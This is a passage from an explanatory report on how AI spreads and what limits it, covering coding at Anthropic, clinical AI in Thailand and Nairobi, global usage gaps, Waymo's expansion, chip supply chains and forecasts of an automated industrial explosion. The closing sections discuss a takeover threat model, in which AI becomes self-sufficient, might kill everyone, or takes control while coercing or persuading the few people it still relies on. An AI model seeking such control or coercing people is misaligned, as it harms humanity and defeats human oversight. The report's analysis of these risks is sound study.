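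The study is more decisive about review. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by changing who did the reviewing:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
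| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The limit on output was therefore partly the company's choice. If it had insisted on careful human review of every change, the extra code would have waited in a queue. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. Hao He and colleagues also measured pull requests, which come well before a release in the table of software stages, so the study does not show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

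The company had several advantages, including no limits on spending for AI tools. Its average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Hao He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

### The laboratories as a test case

AI should be easiest to adopt in the AI laboratories, which have the newest models, skilled staff, little old code and a strong commercial reason to use their own products. If a lack of ordinary complements were all that held AI back, the laboratories should show what happens once those complements are in place.

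Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI.

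These claims are compatible because they are about different things. Anthropic accepts that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers, and that the share depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts. For example, if an engineer used to write a function in ten minutes and now spends nine minutes describing it to an AI and checking the result, AI writes all of the code but saves only one minute.

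Even a real speed-up in coding would be diluted. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company has run into Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes eight times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/8).

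If coding was 40 percent of the work, faster coding makes the whole about 1.5 times faster. For the overall pace to double, coding would need to have been at least 57 percent of the work. Anthropic says the constraint is now human code review. Research also needs experiments on new models, which take computing power and time no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

A scarce input, reviewers, therefore explains the laboratories' experience best. A shortage of skills or of willingness to reorganise explains little of it, although reviewers are a complement in a wider sense. Missing capability also matters, since a model that could reliably check its own work would remove the need for most reviewers. So the result does not refute people who expect explosive growth, because they expect it only once AI can do nearly every step. It does count against reading the 80 percent figure as a sign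 that progress has already accelerated by a similar amount.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's self-reported numbers. The September finding is more believable than the earlier ones because a company that sells coding tools gains nothing by reporting that they have not doubled its pace. That finding also leaves room for a sizable speed-up, since the 15 to 20 percent that Amodei estimated in February could have grown to 30 to 40 percent by September and still been far short of a doubling.

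## The same AI system in different surroundings

An AI laboratory is an unusually good place to use AI, so a system that is useful there may not be useful in a rural clinic or on an unfamiliar street. Its inputs may differ from those it learned on, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool and as happens when a model trained on sharp photographs receives blurred ones. The system may also work well in a place that can't act on its answers, such as a clinic where nobody is free to treat the patients it diagnoses, or Fukuyama's city without clean water.

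An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose that 100 people in a district have an eye disease that needs treatment. The local clinic gets usable photographs of 80 percent of them, the AI system detects the disease in 90 percent of the usable photographs, and 60 percent of the patients it refers actually reach a specialist. The number treated is

100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 43.

A perfect model would raise this to 48. Getting 90 percent of the referred patients to a specialist would raise it to 65. A laboratory test measures only the model's 90 percent, which is already the highest of the three figures.

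### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, only 200 of them retina specialists, so software that could read photographs of the retina looked useful. In tests on stored images, such software detected more than 90 percent of the cases that needed a referral.

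For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's system. Before it arrived, nurses assessed each photograph, some much better than others, and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. The system was meant to give quick, consistent readings, but it accepted only images above a certain quality, which clinics with limited resources could not always produce.

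The quality threshold exists because a system that guesses from a poor image may clear somebody who needs treatment. But somebody still has to retake a rejected photograph or read it without the system. It is hard to say whether the clinics lacked a complement or the model lacked a capability, since better equipment and more time per patient would have helped, and so would a model that could read worse photographs.

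The programme continued, and *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study within Thailand's national screening programme, found that the system did about as well as retina specialists. When it cleared a patient it was right 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for the specialists. The study, funded by Google and a Bangkok hospital, still advised large screening programmes in poorer countries to take workflows and local conditions into account. These figures measure accuracy, not how many more patients went on to get treatment. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, an AI tool for health care can take years to get from initial research to a useful product.

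### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025 Penda gave half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

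*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of the visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. About 29 percent of their visits had a diagnostic error, compared with 35 percent for clinicians without the tool, and about 49 percent had a treatment error, compared with 57 percent.

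Those results come from March and April, after a first month in which clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it. The reductions in errors for the two periods were:

| Kind of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The model was the same in both periods, but Penda changed how it introduced the tool. Warnings had often arrived too late, so Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. They also stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning was useless, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda also told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved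 compared with their colleagues. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, both among clinicians who could see the warnings and among those for whom the software recorded warnings but hid them. The figure then fell to 20 percent in the first group and stayed at about 40 percent in the second.

This is fairly good evidence that the way the system was introduced mattered, though it can't show how much. The first-month estimates for diagnosis and treatment are so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero or nearly as large as the later one, and the effect on ordering tests went slightly the other way. Clinicians had also had more practice by March, and because the coaching, practice and faster software all came within a few weeks of one another, the study can't separate their effects.

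The model mattered too. In 2019 and 2020 Penda had installed simple rule-based reminders. Together with other efforts to improve care, they raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year, but they covered only some common conditions. An early version of AI Consult could comment on almost anything, but clinicians had to open it themselves and used it in only about 60 percent of visits. OpenAI, which paid for the study and helped analyse it, credits the results to a capable model, a design that fitted the clinicians' work, and active efforts to get them to use it.

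Fewer errors did not clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, in which treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest. The groups were spread unevenly over the clinics, and after adjusting for this the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit to patients' health. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

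One reason the result was weak is that few treatments fail. Among 1,000 patients, about 20 failures would occur without the AI system, so cutting failures by a quarter would prevent five. The trial analysed 9,347 people, but Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference.

Another reason is that clinicians often did not follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and judged about 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of the cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in the rest. The experts thought most of these decisions were not justified. Agweyu and colleagues offered no incentives for following the advice because they wanted to see how the tool performed in routine care. To measure how much coaching adds,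 a trial would need to compare clinicians without the tool, clinicians with it, and clinicians with both the tool and coaching.

The tool might do better or worse in other clinics. Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda already audits its care regularly, so clinics with lower standards may have more to gain. But AI Consult depends on electronic records, which Penda has kept since 2017, and a clinic that keeps its notes on paper would have to switch to electronic records first. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents the clinics saved on antibiotics, but the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of the records system or the staff who made the tool work.

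When patients ask an AI system directly, no clinician checks its advice before they decide what to do. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. This is another reason not to infer a system's effect from its score on medical questions.

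### Countries without the connections

Some countries lack physical infrastructure that AI depends on. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) puts the second-quarter figures at 28.8 and 16.2 percent.

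Microsoft reports that the gap widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's proportional lead barely changed.

Microsoft attributes the gap to a lack of reliable electricity, internet access and digital skills. The last two columns use its figures to estimate roughly how much each factor could explain, assuming that AI use in the South would rise in proportion as that factor rose to the North's level.

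| | North | South | AI use in the South at the North's level | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 17.0% | 13% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 21.1% | 47% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 22.4% | 58% |

The rows overlap, since most people without electricity are also offline, so they can't be added up. By this estimate, internet access accounts for about half of the gap. That may be too high, because Microsoft adjusts its usage data for the share of people who are online, and this adjustment creates some of the link between internet access and usage. The figure in the first row may be too low, because a household counts as having electricity even if the power fails every evening.

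Countries without internet connections will have few users, but among countries where nearly everyone is online, access predicts little about how many people use AI. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* compares the Nordic countries using Microsoft's later data, in which 49.4 percent of working-age people in Norway use AI but only 30.6 percent in Finland. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranks 21st in AI use.

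Language is another complement, and AI developers can supply it themselves. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that AI's stronger performance in English has slowed its spread in places that mainly use other languages. Microsoft gives South Korea as an example of a country where performance in the local language improved. ChatGPT use surged there after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean, and the share of Koreans using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. Korea's networks hardly changed in those months, so the better model is a more likely cause. AI use in Japan also grew as models improved, but new government policies took effect at around the same time. Both countries are rich and have a lot of text online in their languages, so developers may take much longer to reach people in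 poorer countries whose languages have little online text.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are still offline, and that 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income ones (ITU 2026). The 2025 edition gave 94 and 23 percent, according to Giga. ITU revises its estimates when new data arrive, so the rise from 23 to 32 percent may not all be growth in internet use.

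About 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so many people can use a chatbot on a phone, without a computer or a fixed line. Their country doesn't need large data centres, because the model runs elsewhere. But in low-income countries only 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income in the least developed countries, compared with 1.2 percent worldwide. Faster 5G networks reach 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones, though this gap matters more for video than for text.

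A model stored on a phone would need no network once installed. It would still need the phone to be charged and powerful enough to run it, and people without a good connection are probably less likely to own a phone that powerful.

People also use AI for different purposes in different regions. According to Infobae, learning and acquiring new skills are prominent uses in the Global South, while people in the Global North mostly look for information and recommendations. If AI tutors work well, each new user in a poor country might gain more than one in a rich country, but user counts don't measure that difference.

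### Driverless cars, one city at a time

Chatbots reach a new country as soon as their makers allow it, whereas driverless taxis arrive one city at a time. Waymo, the leading American operator, uses ordinary streets, but it must still show that its cars can handle each new place and get permission to operate there. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that fully driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American cities.

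Waymo went through several steps to launch in San Diego. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the two state permits, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) covers the end of supervised driving, and *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* (UA.News) reports the launch.

| Date | Step in San Diego |
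|---|---|
| 2025 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the area |
| July 2026 | Waymo announces that it will remove the human supervisors from its cars |
| August 2026 | The California Public Utilities Commission gives the final approval |
| September 2026 | The public can book rides in an area of about 50 square miles |
| November 2026 | Waymo extends the area north to La Jolla |

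Starting with 50 square miles lets the company control the inputs its cars receive. The cars only have to drive in the places it has chosen, and it can add harder places later. In Los Angeles the area had reached 210 square miles before the latest extension, two years after the service opened.

Waymo's expansion has become much faster. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that the company's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by early 2026, while it went from a few markets to 15. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow innovation fits the early years of driverless cars, but Waymo's growth shows that the cars could spread quickly once they were safe enough to run without a driver.

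It is harder to tell whether the safety record carries over to new cities. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, although around 80 percent of those reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury. The company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. But an average across all cities could hide a worse record in a new one, because the older cities supply many of the miles. A better test would be to compare the crash rate in each new city's first months with San Francisco's over the same period.

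The remaining delays have less to do with driving. Some San Diego officials objected to the taxis and asked the state for more say over when and where they run. Drivers there complain that Waymo's electric cars fill the public charging stations. In Los Angeles, passengers still cannot take a Waymo to or from the international airport. The airport plans to admit the taxis once its new passenger train is finished. The train was due in 2023 and will open in February 2027 at the earliest.

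## Whether AI could maintain and extend the infrastructure it runs on

A driverless taxi needs public chargers and computer chips, and the chips come through a long supply chain that in places depends on a single company. Chatbots and coding agents depend on the same chain. If AI is to supply the complements it lacks, it will eventually have to extend this chain too, because more AI labour takes more chips and more electricity.

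### The supply chain in 2026

Chipmakers use lithography to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes (International Business Times Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at one of Samsung's American chip factories. ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 68 a year (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent for 2028, but it now expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more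 wafers, so chip output can grow somewhat faster than the number of machines.

A factory for advanced chips costs $10 billion to $25 billion. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take months, and a change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350. Engineers therefore have to run wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and run more, which has usually taken a year or two for the newest chips. The Samsung engineer doubts that simulation could replace these trials, because nobody fully understands how the steps interact and some defects appear only in mass production. Kelly makes the same argument about experiments.

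AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix of South Korea makes about 57 percent of it. In March the chairman of its parent group said that the supply of wafers was more than 20 percent below demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). In July SK Hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026). Its main rivals, Samsung and Micron, should open new plants in 2028, but in October SK Hynix said that the shortage would last through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. SK Hynix gains when its customers expect a shortage, but they seem to believe the forecast, since long-term agreements already cover more than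 half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

The shortage also affects people who use AI. Memory makers have moved production from ordinary chips to the kind that AI needs, and in February the research firm Gartner predicted that smartphone shipments would fall 8.4 percent in 2026 and personal computer shipments 10.4 percent. AI's hardware therefore competes for memory with the phones that people in poorer countries need to use AI at all.

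Finished chips go into data centres. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a server with eight AI processors costs about $275,000. The building, cooling, power equipment and network connections bring the total per server to about $425,000. Each server draws about 12 kilowatts, so a site that supplies its servers with a gigawatt could run about 83,000 of them and would cost about $35 billion.

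People also have to maintain this infrastructure. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI mentions the workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawl through tight spaces to connect it. The most advanced chip factories run almost automatically, but people still repair the machines, and an American industry association expects that 39 percent of chip factories' technician jobs may be vacant by 2030. Smaller supplies can also fail. In *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last until 2030*, Maruccia cites a drone strike on a plant in Qatar that supplies helium.

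### Physical limits and legal ones

The table separates limits that people could change from those that no amount of money or political will could remove. The times come from the Samsung engineer, the chairman of SK Group and Binder.

| Link | Time to expand | Physical limits | Limits people could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 12 to 18 months from order to delivery | Precise grinding, assembly and calibration | One maker, with its own specialised suppliers |
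| Advanced chip factories | 2 to 4 years to build | Concrete needs about a month to harden, and wafers take months to process | Permits, and how many factories firms decide to build |
| Memory | 4 to 5 years for more wafers | Much the same as for other chips | How much three large companies invest |
| Electricity | About 4 years to double, even with all labour automated | Power stations need a great deal of equipment | Grid approvals and climate policy |
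| Technicians | 10 weeks to 2 years of training | Time to learn | Pay and training places |

Physical limits explain only part of these times. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a robot factory can be built in six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Concrete hardens at the same speed in both places, so much of the gap must come from things people could change, such as permits, although China's clusters of suppliers probably help too.

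A fully automated economy would also have to choose its source of electricity. Binder writes that the world has plenty of coal but that burning it on the scale he imagines would be catastrophic for the climate. He calculates that the economy would double in about a year and a half on solar power and batteries, compared with under eleven months on fossil fuels at today's extraction costs. He has since agreed with a reader that the four hours of battery storage he assumed are not enough, so the difference is probably larger.

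Binder doubts that law could stop an automated economy, because investors would move to the next state or country and places that refused to automate would fall behind. The argument is plausible for robot factories, which many countries could build. It is less convincing for advanced chips, because making them requires machines from one Dutch company. A government that controlled exports of those machines would have much more influence than one that regulated robots. Governments can also act quickly. The United States briefly restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

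### How quickly factories could build more factories

Binder's main argument, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he expects growth to speed up once investment can add workers as well as machines. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put most of its output into building more factories and robots.

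Growth would then depend on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves. For example, let factories and machines worth 100 coins produce 70 coins' worth of new equipment a year, after paying for materials, while 9 coins' worth wears out. If the remaining 61 coins' worth goes into use as soon as it is ready, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year. The time it takes to double is

ln 2 / 0.61 = 0.69 / 0.61 = 1.1 years.

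Binder does this calculation for the whole economy, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method. He uses US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from one another, together with the equipment each one holds. He assumes that machines replace all human labour but production methods stay as they were in 2017. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

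| Assumption | Machines used as much as now | Machines running round the clock, with pauses for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The economy must build the robots and computers that replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel production need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and new buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
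| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots and computers barely affect the doubling time, while people's consumption nearly doubles it. These figures describe an economy already rearranged for growth, with about sixteen times as much of its output coming from machinery as in America now. Getting there would take several years. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he also lets production methods change, and the economy's doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

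Binder's result is close to other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar from 2025. Their agreement is not evidence that full automation will happen, because they all assume it. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

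The last row uses a doubling time of roughly fifteen years, the figure Hanson gives for the industrial-era economy in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias.

| Doubling time | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Time to reach 10 times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 times | 1,024 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 2 times | 4 times | 16.6 years |
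| 15 years | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 50 years |

Binder thinks that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Once growth was under way, reaching that level would take a few years if output doubled every year, and most of a generation if it doubled every five. The doubling time also affects his warning about military power. A country that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much if output doubled every year, but only about a third more if it doubled every five. A five-year doubling time would still be three times as fast as Hanson's figure for the industrial era, but it would give institutions far more time to respond than a one-year doubling time.

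### Where the one-year estimate is weakest

The Samsung engineer expects growth in chip production to be much closer to the five-year case. Even assuming capable humanoid robots and AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer predicts that capacity for the most advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of the 14 percent now forecast. At these rates, capacity doubles in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer's reason is that chipmakers are held back by waiting for lithography machines, buildings and test wafers, not by design and planning.

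Readers raised the same problem in comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, and that firms can make up for long delays by building more capacity at once. Share of cost is a poor guide here, because a shortage of even a cheap input can hold up production. Binder's tables also average over whole industries, so a shortage at one company might not show up in them. He accepted that this was possible and said he would look into it.

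Binder's answer depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. He uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose low and high ends differ by a factor of many thousands. At the central value, one server replaces about 130 workers. If AI needed 100 times as much computing, a server would replace about one worker, and the economy would need an enormous number of the chips that are now scarce. He agrees that very inefficient AI could hold growth back, but he expects falling computing costs to solve this fairly soon.

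The two forecasts also cover different periods. The engineer starts from today's factories and looks two or three years ahead, while Binder calculates what an economy could sustain after rebuilding itself. Chip production could therefore grow slowly for several years and much faster later. The engineer would reconsider if ASML's output rose from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's planned 30 percent increase would bring it to about 90.

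Robots are the other uncertain part. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. But that is a tiny number, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. A humanoid uses about six of one common type, and factories make about three million of those a year, enough for only about 500,000 robots even if every reducer went into a humanoid. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

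They assume that people run this expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They also look at how earlier emergencies affected production. American fighter aircraft production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War sped it up, and by 2.8 a year after that, doubling about every eight months. This shows that production of a complicated product can match Binder's rates for a few years. But the aircraft makers could take over car factories and workers from the rest of the economy, and a whole economy has no such outside source.

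Binder estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, it earns about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. Lee's main worry is repair. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and costs $4,000 to fix, the robot earns only $1,000 a week and takes 30 weeks to pay for itself. If the repair costs $5,000, the robot never pays for itself. Lee once thought sidewalk delivery robots were about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company that makes them was much bigger, but the robots were still not common.

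Binder and Cotra agree with Patel that robots mainly lack good control. As evidence, Binder cites the remote-controlled arms that people have used to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. These arms show what machines can do, but not whether they can do it cheaply for years, because operators used them only where a person could not go. Lee thinks the hands, energy use and durability of today's humanoid robots fall well short of the human body's.

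### AI that needs nobody

AI systems that can grow quickly with some human help may still be unable to manage without people. Cotra, who works at METR, described the stricter condition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, calling a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need chips, power plants, factories, mines and robots that could run all of them.

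Just to keep running, such an AI population would have to repair its power lines and buildings and replace worn-out machines. To grow, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into wafers and then chips, and build data centres and power stations for them. It would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran out, and cope with the heat and pollution from its industry.

If everyone died while people were still maintaining the power grid, AI systems that knew how to do the work might not have enough robots in place to take over. Cotra accepts this dependence on deployment because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. Chip companies and AI laboratories are used to new technology and face less regulation than hospitals. Her expectation is reasonable for chip design and AI research, which happen on computers, but less obviously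 so for a power company or a quartz mine.

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 percent chance within twenty and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both have followed AI closely for years, so such a large gap shows how little evidence there is. One disagreement is about workers' unwritten knowledge. Lee says that thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular chip-making machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such jobs because they are valuable, and expects later systems to work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. Her answer is stronger for the chip factory than for the many obscure suppliers behind it, where training an AI system for each job would earn less. For those suppliers,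 her argument relies on general-purpose robots.

Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99 percent of most jobs and people to do the rest. Binder argues that growth could be fast even if people still had to do one task in twenty. Production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, he says, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. Needing people for a few percent of tasks would hardly slow growth at first, but it rules out self-sufficiency, because the economy would eventually stop without them. An industrial explosion could therefore happen long before AI could survive without people. Conversely, an economy in which AI was barely self-sufficient might grow quite slowly.

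A more useful measure may be how many people AI still depends on. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She would like somebody to count the jobs people do at each stage of the supply chain and track how the total changes. Lee can imagine AI directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks that would still take tens of millions of workers, because someone has to be at the right mine in Chile when the machine there gets stuck. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

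She cares about the number because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. That protects people only partially. She warns that AI might take control while still relying on people, and a small number of people would be easier to coerce or persuade than tens of millions.

Current AI systems are far from being able to maintain and extend the infrastructure they run on. Cotra wrote in January that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could not run a vending machine at a profit. In August Binder compared watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. AI systems have improved quickly since January, but robots are further behind. Cotra thinks AI might avoid the need for humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built anything like this, so there is no trend from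 which to estimate when it might happen.

### If the chips stopped coming

There is no good estimate of how long existing AI systems would last if chip production stopped. The answer depends partly on how quickly processors fail. At an illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year, half would still be running after about thirteen years, while at 20 percent, half would be gone in about three. Official depreciation rates do not help much because, as Binder notes, they partly reflect newer models making old ones obsolete. Without new chips, old ones would stay useful until they broke.

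Better software could make up for failed processors for a while. If a tenth of the processors failed each year but programmers got 30 percent more work out of each remaining one, total output would still grow by 17 percent a year (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually. Owners could also take parts from broken servers and keep the remaining processors for their most valuable work. Free chatbots would probably disappear long before the systems that banks or armies pay for.

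All of this assumes that people are still there to do the repairs and run the power stations. Without them, the electricity would probably fail long before the chips wore out, though nobody seems to have worked out how long the electricity would last either.

Restarting production could be harder than keeping old chips running. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the factories working again. The Samsung engineer writes that a new technician can learn an entry-level job in eight to ten weeks, but that is with experienced people teaching them. After a long stoppage, few of those people might be left. Chipmakers could limit the damage by keeping a few factories running and staffed even when they were unprofitable.
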